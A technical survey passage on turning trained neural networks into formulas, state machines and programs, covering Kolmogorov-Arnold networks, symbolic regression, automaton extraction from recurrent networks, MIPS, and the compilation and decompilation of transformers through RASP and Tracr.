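Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KAN*, are meant to be easier to turn into formulas. Each connection in a KAN applies a learned function of one variable instead of a weight, and the neurons add up the results. For example, a KAN can multiply two positive numbers by adding their logarithms and applying an exponential to the sum. After training, software compares each learned function with a library of named functions, replaces it with the best match, and combines the pieces layer by layer into one formula, as *KAN-SR* (2025) describes.

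The learned curves often match nothing in the library. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2025) describe a KAN trained on sin(x)/x whose outputs were accurate, although none of its curves resembled a short expression. On data about the strength of concrete, a typical KAN had 448 active curves, and almost none closely matched a single named function. Replacing the curves one at a time causes further errors, because each replacement changes the inputs to later curves. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) instead tests each replacement inside the whole network, which cut the median test error by up to 99.8 per cent.

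Bagrow and Bongard's solution is to make named functions available during training, each with a switch, and to penalise the number switched on. On the concrete data this left 61 active curves, of which 78 per cent closely matched a single named function. The network explained 89.4 per cent of the variation in strength, slightly less than the ordinary KAN's 91.5 per cent, but a formula that combines 61 curves is still hard to read. Like Cranmer and colleagues' approach, this one requires training a new network.

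KANs are also not clearly better than ordinary networks in general. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) compared the two at the same size or amount of computation in *KAN or MLP* and found that KANs did better only at representing formulas. Ordinary networks did as well on formulas when they used the same kind of curve as KANs. In the physics problem studied in *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026), which network did better depended on whether they were trained for the same number of passes through the data or the same number of seconds.

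### Formulas inside larger networks

Recent work applies Cranmer and colleagues' approach to larger networks. In *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) replaced every learned function in networks that predict properties of materials and molecules with formulas. The network that predicts the energy with which molecules stick to metal surfaces had a cross-validation error of 0.19 electronvolts. The most accurate set of formulas had an error of 0.23 but contained 1,912 terms, and a set with 801 terms had an error of 0.27. Both sets are explicit but too long to understand by reading, and Yao and colleagues prune them further before interpreting them.

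Tan and colleagues' software, SymTorch, can record the inputs and outputs of any part of a network, fit formulas to them and run the network with the formulas in place of that part. They tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Each of these layers takes in and returns 1,536 numbers, too many for symbolic regression, so they compressed the inputs to 32 weighted sums and the outputs to eight, and fitted a formula to each of the eight. They replaced the least important layers first.

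They measured the damage in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. A model that always split its probability equally among ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. The table shows the increase over the original model's perplexity of 10.79.

| Layers changed | Replaced by formulas | Compressed only | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
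| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the compression, since keeping the original layer between compressed inputs and outputs does about as much damage as the formulas. But removing the least important layer altogether raises perplexity by 0.57 (last column), so the formulas restore only about a fifth of what that layer contributes. The results were far worse in other layers. In the model's second layer, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raised it by 1,982.

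### Physics, language and the wrong variables

Udrescu and Tegmark list the properties that make formulas in physics easy to find. The variables have units, the functions are smooth and often symmetrical or separable, and each operation involves only one or two quantities. Language mostly lacks these properties. Tokens have no units, and the mapping from countries to their capitals is not smooth. A language model has to store a great many facts like these capitals, and no short formula can hold them.

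Fitting a formula to a network's outputs can produce the wrong formula even for simple arithmetic. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to a small language model's answers to three-digit multiplication problems, and their selection rule chose x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)). The correct formula, x₀x₁, was also a candidate, but the rule selected the one with the sine because that formula fitted some of the model's mistakes.

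Symbolic regression can also fail to find a meaningful law when a network models a physical system. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that predicts the paths of planets very well, but symbolic regression on its predicted forces produced a nonsensical law. Cranmer and colleagues succeeded partly because they built forces between pairs into the network and gave the search Δx, Δy and r as well as raw coordinates. When they ran symbolic regression directly on the coordinates of six particles, it returned an equation for the acceleration of particle 2 that did not contain that particle's position.

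That equation fitted badly, so it was easy to reject, but a tidier formula can be more misleading. From one network trained on particles joined by springs, they extracted 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz. This formula is short and plausible, but it omits the springs' natural length, so the force it describes never switches from pulling to pushing. Formulas can also include irrelevant variables. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) reports that when researchers added a column of random numbers to data on friction, AI Feynman and three other programs included that column in their formulas.

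A wrong variable is hardest to detect when it does predict the answer. Cranmer and colleagues repeated their dark-matter experiment without telling the network the halos' masses. The new formula used the halos' relative speeds, and its error of 0.120 was about the same as the hand-designed formula's. They suggest that speed stands in for mass because heavier halos pull their neighbours along faster. The formula is useful to astronomers, who can observe speeds more directly than masses. But anyone who took it as a causal law would conclude that speeding up a halo's neighbours puts more matter around it. ProPublica made a similar inference when it concluded from a well-fitting model that COMPAS depended on race.

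## Turning recurrent networks into state machines and Python code

A formula takes a fixed number of inputs, but many tasks involve sequences of any length. Adding two binary numbers, for example, takes one step per digit, and each step depends on the carry from the step before. A program for such a task needs a loop and some memory, and a recurrent network has both.

### Hidden states that coincide

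At step t, a recurrent network reads a symbol xₜ and computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), yₜ = g(hₜ),

where h is the hidden state, meaning the activations it carries forward, and y is the output. The hidden state is a list of decimal numbers, so it could in principle be different after every sequence the network reads.

Suppose a recurrent network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether it has read an odd number of 1s so far. If its hidden state is exactly the same after "1" as after "100", its outputs will also be the same for any input that follows, because the network keeps no other record of what it has read. If enough hidden states coincide, every symbol leads from one known state to another, and the network is a finite-state machine. This task needs only two states, odd and even. Reading a 1 switches between them, and reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged.

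In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network of 100 ReLU units on this task to see how hidden states come to coincide. They used every string of up to ten symbols and extracted a state machine after each pass through the data. At first the machine grew into a tree with a separate state for each string, effectively memorising the answers. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once the machine was finite, the network was right on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged had identical later outputs.

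Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to continuity. If two nearby hidden states require the same outputs and one already produces them, moving the other towards it is often the fastest way to reduce the error. Their theory predicts that states merge only with enough data and small enough initial weights, so not every network that fits its training data will become a finite-state machine.

### Dividing the hidden space into cells

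In practice, hidden states that should be identical are often only close together. Early extractors assumed that each state of the machine appears as a cluster of hidden states, an assumption that *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls the clustering hypothesis.

The best-known early method is from Omlin and Giles (1996), *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*. Each neuron in their networks outputs a number between 0 and 1. They divide this range into q equal intervals, so N neurons give qᴺ cells, and they treat each cell as a possible state. Starting from the cell that contains the initial hidden state, the method feeds the network each symbol and records which cell it moves to. It repeats this from every new cell until it finds no more. A standard algorithm then merges any states that behave identically on all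 further input.

In their worked example, a network with two neurons accepts (outputs yes for) any string without three 0s in a row. With q = 3, the method visits six of the nine cells. Merging reduces these six to the four states the task requires: the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, or three in a row have already occurred.

If q is too small, a cell can contain hidden states that behave differently. Omlin and Giles therefore start at q = 2 and increase it until the machine classifies every training string correctly. They tested this on a language defined by a random ten-state machine. Networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 4.59 per cent of random strings of length 1,000, while the machines extracted from them misclassified 0.02 per cent. Machines extracted with a larger q also fitted the training strings, but misclassified 4.41 per cent.

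The extracted machines did better because a network's hidden state becomes less stable as the string gets longer, whereas a machine is always in exactly one of its states. Like abs(x) for the one-line network, the smallest machine does the task better than the network, so it is an imperfect copy of it. Extraction could not make up for poor training, though. When the networks were trained on 100 strings, they misclassified 47 per cent of the long strings, and the machines extracted from them still misclassified 37 per cent.

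The method is impractical for larger networks because there are too many cells. Even with q = 2, a network with 50 neurons has 2⁵⁰ cells, about a thousand trillion. Another difficulty is that the same symbol may lead from one cell to two different cells, depending on where the hidden state lies within the first cell. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, extractors commonly keep the more frequent transition, which makes the machine wrong whenever the network takes the other one.

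### Membership queries, equivalence queries and counterexamples

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) relies less on the hidden states. It builds its machine with L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a string belongs to the language, which is decided by whether the network accepts it. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine is correct. If it is not, the answer must include a counterexample, a string on which the machine is wrong.

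L* finds which strings lead to different states by adding endings to them. In the language of balanced brackets, the strings "(" and "((" are both unbalanced, but adding ")" balances only the first, so they must lead to different states. Once its table of answers has no gaps or contradictions, L* proposes the smallest machine that fits it. Each counterexample supplies a new ending, which forces L* to add at least one state.

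Equivalence queries are hard to answer because nobody can run a network on every possible string. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by building a second, rougher machine whose states are cells, or groups of the network's hidden states. At first, one cell contains all the hidden states. The method then searches both machines in parallel for two strings that reach the same cell but different states in L*'s machine. Because those states differ, there is some ending that makes L*'s machine accept one string and reject the other. The method adds that ending to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network classifies either extended string differently from L*'s machine, that string is a counterexample. If both classifications match, the cell was too coarse, and the method splits it.

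Every counterexample is a string on which the network and L*'s machine differ, and L*'s machine never has more states than the network's behaviour requires. But the two machines can match each other while both differ from the network.

Weiss and colleagues tried the method on nine networks trained on random ten-state languages with three letters. Eight of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states, and one had 155. On random strings of length 1,000, the machines' average fidelity was 99.9 per cent. Each extraction took at most 30 seconds. On the same networks, Omlin and Giles's method had not produced a complete machine after 1,000 seconds, and its partial machines often had more than 60,000 states.

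### Mistakes that test sets missed

The search for counterexamples also exposed mistakes in networks that had seemed perfect. One network, trained to recognise balanced brackets in strings that also contained letters, classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Successive counterexamples led L* to extend the extracted machine one level of nesting at a time, and the second-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. When Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the extracted machine reached a nesting depth of only two, and they did not find the mistake.

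Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. In a few seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Weiss and colleagues report that they often found such mistakes in networks with perfect test scores.

For the email network, the extraction failed. After about three minutes, L* proposed a machine with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next attempt ran out of time. So the method can be a useful test even when it does not return a usable program. But it only finds disagreements between the network and a proposed machine, so a person still has to recognize that "25.net" is not an email address.

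### MIPS and the smallest network that works

A correct state machine doesn't always make the algorithm clear. For example, readers of the table for binary addition have to work out that it describes carrying. Michaud and colleagues' method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), replaces the table with formulas and returns Python code.

MIPS trains its own network instead of starting from an existing one, and looks for the smallest that can do the task. Five numbers describe the network's shape: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of each of the two small networks that compute f and g. There are about 75 million possible shapes. MIPS ranks them, putting shallow networks first, then those with short hidden states, then those with narrow layers. It trains five networks from different starting weights for each shape it tries. It moves on to larger shapes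 until one of the five gets every example in a test batch right, then works back to find the smallest shape that succeeds.

The resulting networks were often tiny. Of the 62 tasks Michaud and colleagues used, 16 needed a hidden state of only one number, and the largest hidden state had 81. The shape alone could be informative. For example, the smallest network that could output the number from k steps earlier had a hidden state of k + 1 numbers, just enough to hold the current number and the previous k.

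### Five steps to simpler weights

Even a tiny network can store its information in an awkward form. To remember a number x, it may store 99 − x, or a mixture of x and something else, as long as g reverses the change. In general, one can multiply the hidden state by any invertible matrix and adjust the weights so that every output stays the same. MIPS uses this freedom to simplify the weights. When the update is linear, it has the form

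hₜ = Whₜ₋₁ + Vxₜ + b,

where W and V are tables of weights and b is a list of constants. MIPS then applies five steps in a fixed order:

1. Whitening rescales the hidden state so that it varies equally in every direction. This only makes the next step numerically more stable.
2. The Jordan step changes coordinates so that, where possible, each number in the hidden state depends only on its own previous value. Where this is impossible, the numbers form chains in which each one passes its value to the next.
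3. The Toeplitz step uses the freedom that remains to simplify V, so that the input enters the hidden state in as few places as possible.
4. De-biasing removes any part of b that has no effect on later hidden states, and adjusts g to compensate.
5. Quantization rounds weights that are very close to whole numbers.

Without these steps, for example, the program for adding up the last five numbers has five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and one of its updates is b − c − d − e + x + 480. With the steps, the program moves each new number down a line of five variables and outputs their sum.

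### From hidden states to bits and integers

MIPS next runs the network on many examples and looks for one of two patterns in the hidden states. If the number of clusters they form is a power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8, MIPS treats the clusters as combinations of bits. Binary addition gives four clusters, for the two bits described earlier. To decide which bit values each cluster stands for, MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for four clusters and 40,320 for eight, but about 21 trillion for sixteen, so this can only work for a few bits.

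The other pattern is a regular grid, which MIPS treats as a set of whole numbers. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and their greatest common divisor is 1.5. Each value is therefore 1.5k + 0.2, with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The value for k = 3 would be 4.7, which does not occur in the data. MIPS can then work with k instead of the original decimals.

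With two or more numbers in the hidden state, the grid is usually slanted, and MIPS compares the areas or volumes of its cells instead of the gaps. Real hidden states are slightly off the grid, so the divisions never come out exactly. MIPS treats small remainders as zero, tries many cut-offs for "small", and keeps the grid that gives the shortest description of the data. If f is linear, MIPS can skip this search and calculate the grid's directions from the weights.

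### Formulas in a Python template

The functions f and g are now lookup tables of bits or whole numbers, and MIPS looks for a formula for each. For bits, it can always list the combinations of inputs that give 1. If the result depends only on how many inputs are 1, it also writes a formula based on that count and keeps the shorter of the two. For whole numbers, it first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it uses the brute-force search from AI Feynman to try formulas of up to six symbols, and accepts one that is right on 100 data points. If this fails too, MIPS inserts a placeholder, and the program runs but gives wrong answers.

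The last step puts the formulas into a template that sets the starting values, loops over the input, updates the variables and collects the outputs. For binary addition, with clearer names than MIPS provides, the program is equivalent to this:

```python
def add(first, second):
    digit, carry = 0, 0
    result = []
    for s, t in zip(first, second):
        digit, carry = s ^ t ^ carry, int(s + t + carry > 1)
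        result.append(digit)
    return result
```

The symbol ^ means "exclusive or", so the output digit is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The carry is 1 when at least two of them are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads their digits from right to left, as 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The first two steps each output 0 and carry 1, and the third outputs 1. Written from right to left, these outputs form 100, which is 4 in binary. The program MIPS generated loops exactly ten times, and the Dafny proof covers ten-digit numbers.

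Some of the other programs are correct but hard to read. The MIPS program that outputs 1 when two bits are both 1 has two stored variables and a condition with six alternatives, although the task requires no memory. Its program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each number, and outputs 884 minus the result.

### Where MIPS succeeded and failed

Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the Python program was right every time. MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, and its success rate varied widely with the type of formula a task required.

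| Type of formula | Tasks | Solved | Example solved | Example not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 | Sum of the last seven numbers | Motion in a magnetic field |
| Boolean (bits) | 15 | 10 | Binary addition | Whether the last three bits alternate |
| Other formulas of whole numbers | 27 | 5 | Running total modulo 3 | Running total modulo 4 |
| MIPS not expected to solve | 2 | 0 | None | Whether the bits so far form a palindrome |

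The success rate of about half applies to networks that were unusually easy to decompile. They were as small as possible, and Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that a network had learned with 100 per cent accuracy. The benchmark therefore excludes networks that make frequent mistakes, which are often the ones people most need to understand.

Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest language model when they ran the test in January 2024. It solved 30, including 11 that MIPS did not, while MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo saw one pair of ten-number lists per task and had three attempts, whereas MIPS trained each network for at least 10,000 steps, with 4,096 examples per step. But GPT-4 Turbo had already learned from a great deal of human-written code. The researchers wanted to show only that MIPS can solve some tasks that a language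 model cannot, and language models have become much better at programming since then.

They identify two main reasons for the failures. In some networks, noise or non-linearity puts a few wrong integers in the lookup table. This happened with the task of subtracting the previous number's absolute value from the current one's. A person can guess the right formula from the table despite the errors, but MIPS needs a formula that fits exactly. Other networks, such as those that find the most frequent number so far, use continuous variables in their hidden state, so there are no clusters or grid to find.

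The six-symbol limit may explain some of the other failures. MIPS solved binary addition but failed at addition in bases 3 to 7. In base 3, the output digit is (s + t + carry) mod 3, which takes seven symbols. If the limit is the cause, searching longer formulas might solve some of these tasks, but the search grows exponentially with formula length, which limits all symbolic regression.

### Transformers and AI agents

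A transformer does not carry a hidden state from one symbol to the next, so extractors need a substitute. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) approximates the transformer with a continuous-state machine, then extracts a finite-state machine from the approximation. The paper describes the transitions as a simulation, not a true account of how transformers process a language. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) criticizes this approach because the approximation is a separately trained recurrent network, and the extracted machine describes that network instead of the transformer. This second paper applies L* directly to the transformer, on the grounds that a transformer must track the state in some form if it can recognise a language defined by a finite-state machine.

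*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracted state machines from the logs of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools. The machine for an airline's customer service agent had six states when they recorded only who or what had acted, and 18 when they also distinguished the tools. The method merges all points in the logs that follow the same type of action, so each state records only the type of the last action. It also deletes any transition that occurs just once, unless it is the only way out of a state. This keeps the machine small, but the deleted transitions may include the rare behaviour that a safety reviewer would most want to see. The machine describes only what the agent did, not how the language model chose its actions.

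### Too many states, or no clear states

Every network on a digital computer has finitely many possible hidden states, because the computer stores each number with a fixed number of bits. There can still be far too many states to list. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that one kind of transformer, without its final softmax, has an exactly equivalent automaton. If the transformer uses d numbers of 16 bits each at every position, the automaton has at least 2¹⁶ᵈ possible states, a number with more than 4,800 digits when d = 1,000.

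Some languages need a huge state machine even though a short program can recognize them. With one kind of bracket, a machine needs only one more state for each level of nesting, as Weiss and colleagues' counterexamples showed. With two kinds, such as ( and [, its state has to record which kind is open at each level. That takes 2,047 states for ten levels and more than two million for twenty. A program can do the same job in a few lines by storing the open brackets in a list and checking each closing bracket against the last entry. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) describes the same exponential growth for a wider class of nested languages, and shows that a transformer can avoid it by using successive layers to process successive levels.

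Hidden states may also fail to cluster even when the data come from a process with only a few states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four unobserved states and six visible symbols. The symbols revealed more about the states in some versions of the experiment than in others. X grouped the transformers' activations into four clusters and compared the transitions between clusters with the true transitions. In the table, 0 means a perfect match, and the last column shows the result with shuffled cluster labels.

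| How much the symbols reveal | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Some | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Very little | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

All the trained transformers predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible, including those in the bottom row, where the clusters were no better than shuffled labels. One explanation is that when the symbols give little information about the state, the best prediction depends on the probability of each of the four states. Those probabilities vary continuously, so a network can represent them without forming four separate clusters.

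In the top row, clustering recovered the transitions fairly well, but it did almost as well on an untrained transformer. When each symbol largely identifies the current state, activations that merely reflect recent symbols are enough to produce the right clusters, so finding those clusters is not evidence that the network learned a state machine. X therefore also used causal interventions, replacing an activation with the centre of a cluster. When the symbols revealed a lot about the state, this moved the transformer's predictions towards those expected for the corresponding state, and using the centre of the wrong cluster moved them further away. When the symbols revealed very little, the choice of cluster made almost no difference.

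## Compiling programs into transformers as a test of extraction

Finite-state machines suit recurrent networks, but a transformer processes all positions at once, so it needs a different kind of program. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing language), a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Researchers can also use RASP to do the reverse of decompilation, writing a program and then calculating weights that carry it out. Because they know which program the compiled network runs, they can check whether an extraction method recovers it.

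### Three operations and the letters of "tart"

Almost every variable in a RASP program is a list with one value for each position in the input. The program starts with two lists, the tokens and their positions, and builds others with three operations. Select compares every pair of positions and returns a table of true and false values. For example, select(tokens, tokens, ==) marks the pairs of positions that hold the same token. Aggregate takes such a table and a list of numbers and, for each row, averages the numbers in the columns marked true. If a row marks the second and third entries of 10, 20, 30, the result for that row is 25. Element-wise functions, such as adding 1, act on each position separately.

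Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head that divides its attention equally among the selected positions. Element-wise functions correspond to the feed-forward layers (MLPs). A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so RASP has no loops that run longer for longer inputs.

Suppose a program has to mark each letter of "tart" with the number of times it occurs. Select can find the matching letters, but aggregate returns an average rather than a total. Putting a marker at the start of the string solves this. Every position selects the marker as well as the matching letters, and the program averages, over the selected positions, a list that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. If a letter occurs w times, the average is 1/(1 + w), and the element-wise function 1/x − 1 converts this to w.

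| Letter | Positions selected (marker = 0) | Average | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0, 1, 4 | 1/3 | 2 |
| a | 0, 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| r | 0, 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| t | 0, 1, 4 | 1/3 | 2 |

RASP bundles the averaging and the final function into one command, so the program has only two lines:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

Weiss and colleagues could work out how many layers and heads a program needs, but did not produce the weights. They trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and on seven of them the best transformer was at least 99.5 per cent accurate. When the task was to count letters after a start marker, the trained head's attention looked much like the program's. But on sorting, transformers with one layer fewer than the program needs still averaged 99 per cent accuracy. They seem to have relied on the small alphabet, counting how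 often each letter occurs and working out the sorted order from the counts. A trained transformer may therefore solve a task without using the program a person would write for it.

### How Tracr turns a program into weights

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It uses the residual stream, a list of numbers that a transformer keeps at each position, as the program's memory. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results to it.

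Tracr first lists the values that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed. It then gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. A numerical variable, such as the average in the table, needs only one direction, and the size of the activation along it is the variable's value. A categorical variable has one direction per category, with a 1 for the current category and 0 for the rest. In the "tart" example, the tokens need four directions, one each for t, a, r and the marker.

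Tracr next translates each operation into a block of weights. For the select step, it builds an attention head that gives a score of 1 to matching letters and the marker, and 0 to everything else. The head multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, so a letter that doesn't match gets e⁻¹⁰⁰ times as much attention as one that does, which is practically nothing. For the first t, the marker and the two t's each get a third of the attention. The head copies only the marker's 1, so it writes 1/3 into the direction for the average. A feed-forward layer then works like a lookup table, turning 1/2 into 1, 1/3 into 2 and so on. Finally, Tracr arranges the blocks in layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.

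Tracr applies fixed rules to code, whereas *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a system that starts from explanations and writes weights to implement them.

### A network with an answer key

Researchers can measure the fidelity of a program extracted from a trained network, but they usually can't check whether the network computes its outputs the same way the program does, because nobody knows how it works. A compiled network is built from a known program, so they can compare the extracted program with the original line by line. Lindner and colleagues report that other researchers soon used Tracr to test a method that finds circuits automatically.

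Matching outputs is a much weaker test than matching code. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated random RASP programs and ran 10,000 of them on 1,000 inputs. About 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program, but only about 5 per cent had identical code. An extracted program can therefore match the network on every test input and still differ from the program the network runs. The correct program may not be unique either, since two different programs can compile to the same weights.

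### Training a network to run Tracr backwards

Someone who knows Tracr's rules could write a decompiler that reverses them, but it would work only on Tracr's own networks. In *Inverse Tracr*, Baker (2023) instead trained a network to convert weights into the corresponding code, hoping that a learned method would extend to other transformers. Researchers can generate as many training examples as their computing resources allow by compiling random programs. Baker trained a decompiler with 774 million weights on about 900,000 examples, compiled from programs of up to 15 operations.

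On new programs, Baker's decompiler got 73 per cent of tokens right but only 0.4 per cent of whole programs. The token score is hard to interpret because unused slots in a line always contain the same filler, which is easy to predict, but if the decompiler misses a line, all the later lines count as wrong. The decompiler had the most trouble with element-wise functions. Tracr merges functions at the same depth into one feed-forward layer, which makes it hard to tell how many there were.

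Thurnherr and Riesen had much more success with about 533,000 shorter programs, of 5 to 12 lines. Their decompiler writes one token at a time, basing each on those before it, while Baker's predicts the whole program at once. On 1,000 new programs, 26 per cent of its answers were identical to the original code, 91 per cent compiled, and 73 per cent gave the same outputs as the original. In one case, the only difference between the original and the answer was that one used abs(x) and the other returned x if it was positive and 0 otherwise, which is equivalent there because x is a count and can't be negative.

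Baker notes that random programs often give the same output for every input, so some of the 73 per cent may have been easy to match. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, a blog post about Thurnherr and Riesen's project, considers this possibility but reports that the decompiler also recovered programs with more complex behaviour. Langosco, one of Baker's supervisors, also worked with others on generating RASP code from weights, according to Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*.

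Neither Baker nor Thurnherr and Riesen tested a decompiler on networks unlike those in its training data. Thurnherr and Riesen drew their test programs from the same random generator as their training programs. They also had to discard most of its output, often because Tracr could not compile it. According to the blog post, the remaining programs may cover too little of what RASP can express.

The closest evidence comes from detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco trained a network on about 4,000 image classifiers to detect backdoors from their weights. Accuracy was above 99 per cent when the triggers resembled those seen in training, but the abstract reports only "some success" with other kinds. Writing out a whole program is much harder, so a learned decompiler would probably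 do worse on unfamiliar networks.

### Why compiled networks are easier to read

Most of a compiled network's weights are zero, and the others form regular patterns, while a trained network's weights are dense and look almost random. A single activation in a compiled network can give the value of a variable, but a trained network may store mixtures of variables, like those that MIPS has to separate. A trained network may also store more variables than its activation space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

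Attention is also sharper in compiled networks. Tracr's heads divide their attention equally among the selected positions and give none to the rest, whereas trained heads can spread it in any proportions. Language models also raise the probability of some next tokens and lower that of others, which RASP cannot express.

An extraction method could work on compiled networks only because of these features, so Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. Failure is usually more informative, although they allow that a method might fail because it depends on features that only trained networks have. In 2026, three years after Tracr, Huang and colleagues still described recovering a compact program from a trained transformer as an open problem when they introduced their own method, based on a RASP variant called D-RASP.

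The size of the decompiler is another obstacle. Thurnherr and Riesen's has about 1,000 times as many weights as the networks it decompiles, so at the same ratio, a language model with a billion weights would need a decompiler with a trillion. They also found that a person can take several minutes to understand even 5 to 12 lines of RASP.

### More realistic networks with less certain answers

Compressing the residual stream can make compiled networks more realistic. Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix to pack the stream's directions into fewer dimensions and left the other weights unchanged. Their example program calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". They compressed its residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss of performance. When they compressed it to 8, the matrix kept the variables the program needs and dropped the directions for irrelevant letters.

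A compressed version of a sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was unexpectedly low, at about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The original has a separate direction for each position to which a token could move, while the compressed network apparently used one direction and let the size of the activation indicate the position. The original program was therefore no longer an exact reference for checking an extracted program, even though training had changed only one matrix. Researchers who want realistic weights have to give training more freedom, but this makes them less sure which program the network runs.

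Baker tested decompilation on two more realistic kinds of network. One had a compressed residual stream. The other started with random weights and was trained until each layer imitated the corresponding layer of a compiled network.

| Source of the weights | Networks in the dataset | Tokens right | Programs with over 70% of tokens right | Whole programs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | about 900,000 | 73.0% | 58% | 0.4% |
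| Tracr, then compression | 150,000 | 66.4% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Training to imitate Tracr | 71,000 | 60.2% | 8% | 0.0% |

Baker trained a separate decompiler for each row, so the table doesn't show how well a decompiler trained on compiled networks would do on the other networks. The smaller datasets may also explain part of the decline. The compressed networks alone took about 20,000 hours of processor time to produce. Even the networks in the bottom row were trained to copy a compiled network layer by layer, and ordinary training does not provide a network to copy.

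Researchers can also make test programs more realistic than random code. *TracrBench* (2024) has language models write RASP programs for specified tasks, such as replacing each element of a list with 0 if its position is even and 1 if its position is odd.

### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to write the algorithm down. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test networks A and B, they make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. They measure how close two networks are by how well a linear transformation can convert one's activations into the other's. If A and B share an interpretation, a variant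 of A should be no closer to A than B is. The score is 1 if the variant is closer in half of the comparisons and 0 if it is always closer.

They first checked the score on compiled networks. They wrote six RASP programs that test whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list, and two use counting to look for duplicates. They then used a technique that Gupta and others published in 2024 to make 100 variants of each compiled network, with different weights and layouts but the same program. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. The average was 0.43 within the group of sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

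Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. But Sun and Toneva made the variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, so someone had to find the circuits first.

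Intermediate scores are difficult to interpret. A comparison between how GPT-2 predicts the next token and how it identifies parts of speech gave a score of 0.48, slightly higher than the average within the group of sorting programs. There is no known correct program for GPT-2 to check this score against, so it is unclear how much the two processes have in common.

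## Decompiling ordinarily trained transformers into RASP

Huang and colleagues decompile an ordinarily trained transformer by first rewriting it as an equivalent program, which is usually far too long to read. They then delete and simplify as much of the program as they can while keeping its predictions close to the transformer's.

### Variables and operations in D-RASP

D-RASP (decompiled RASP) has the same basic operations as RASP but uses numbers where RASP uses true and false. An activation variable holds a list of numbers at each position in the input. A selector variable holds one number for each pair of positions, measuring how strongly one position attends to the other.

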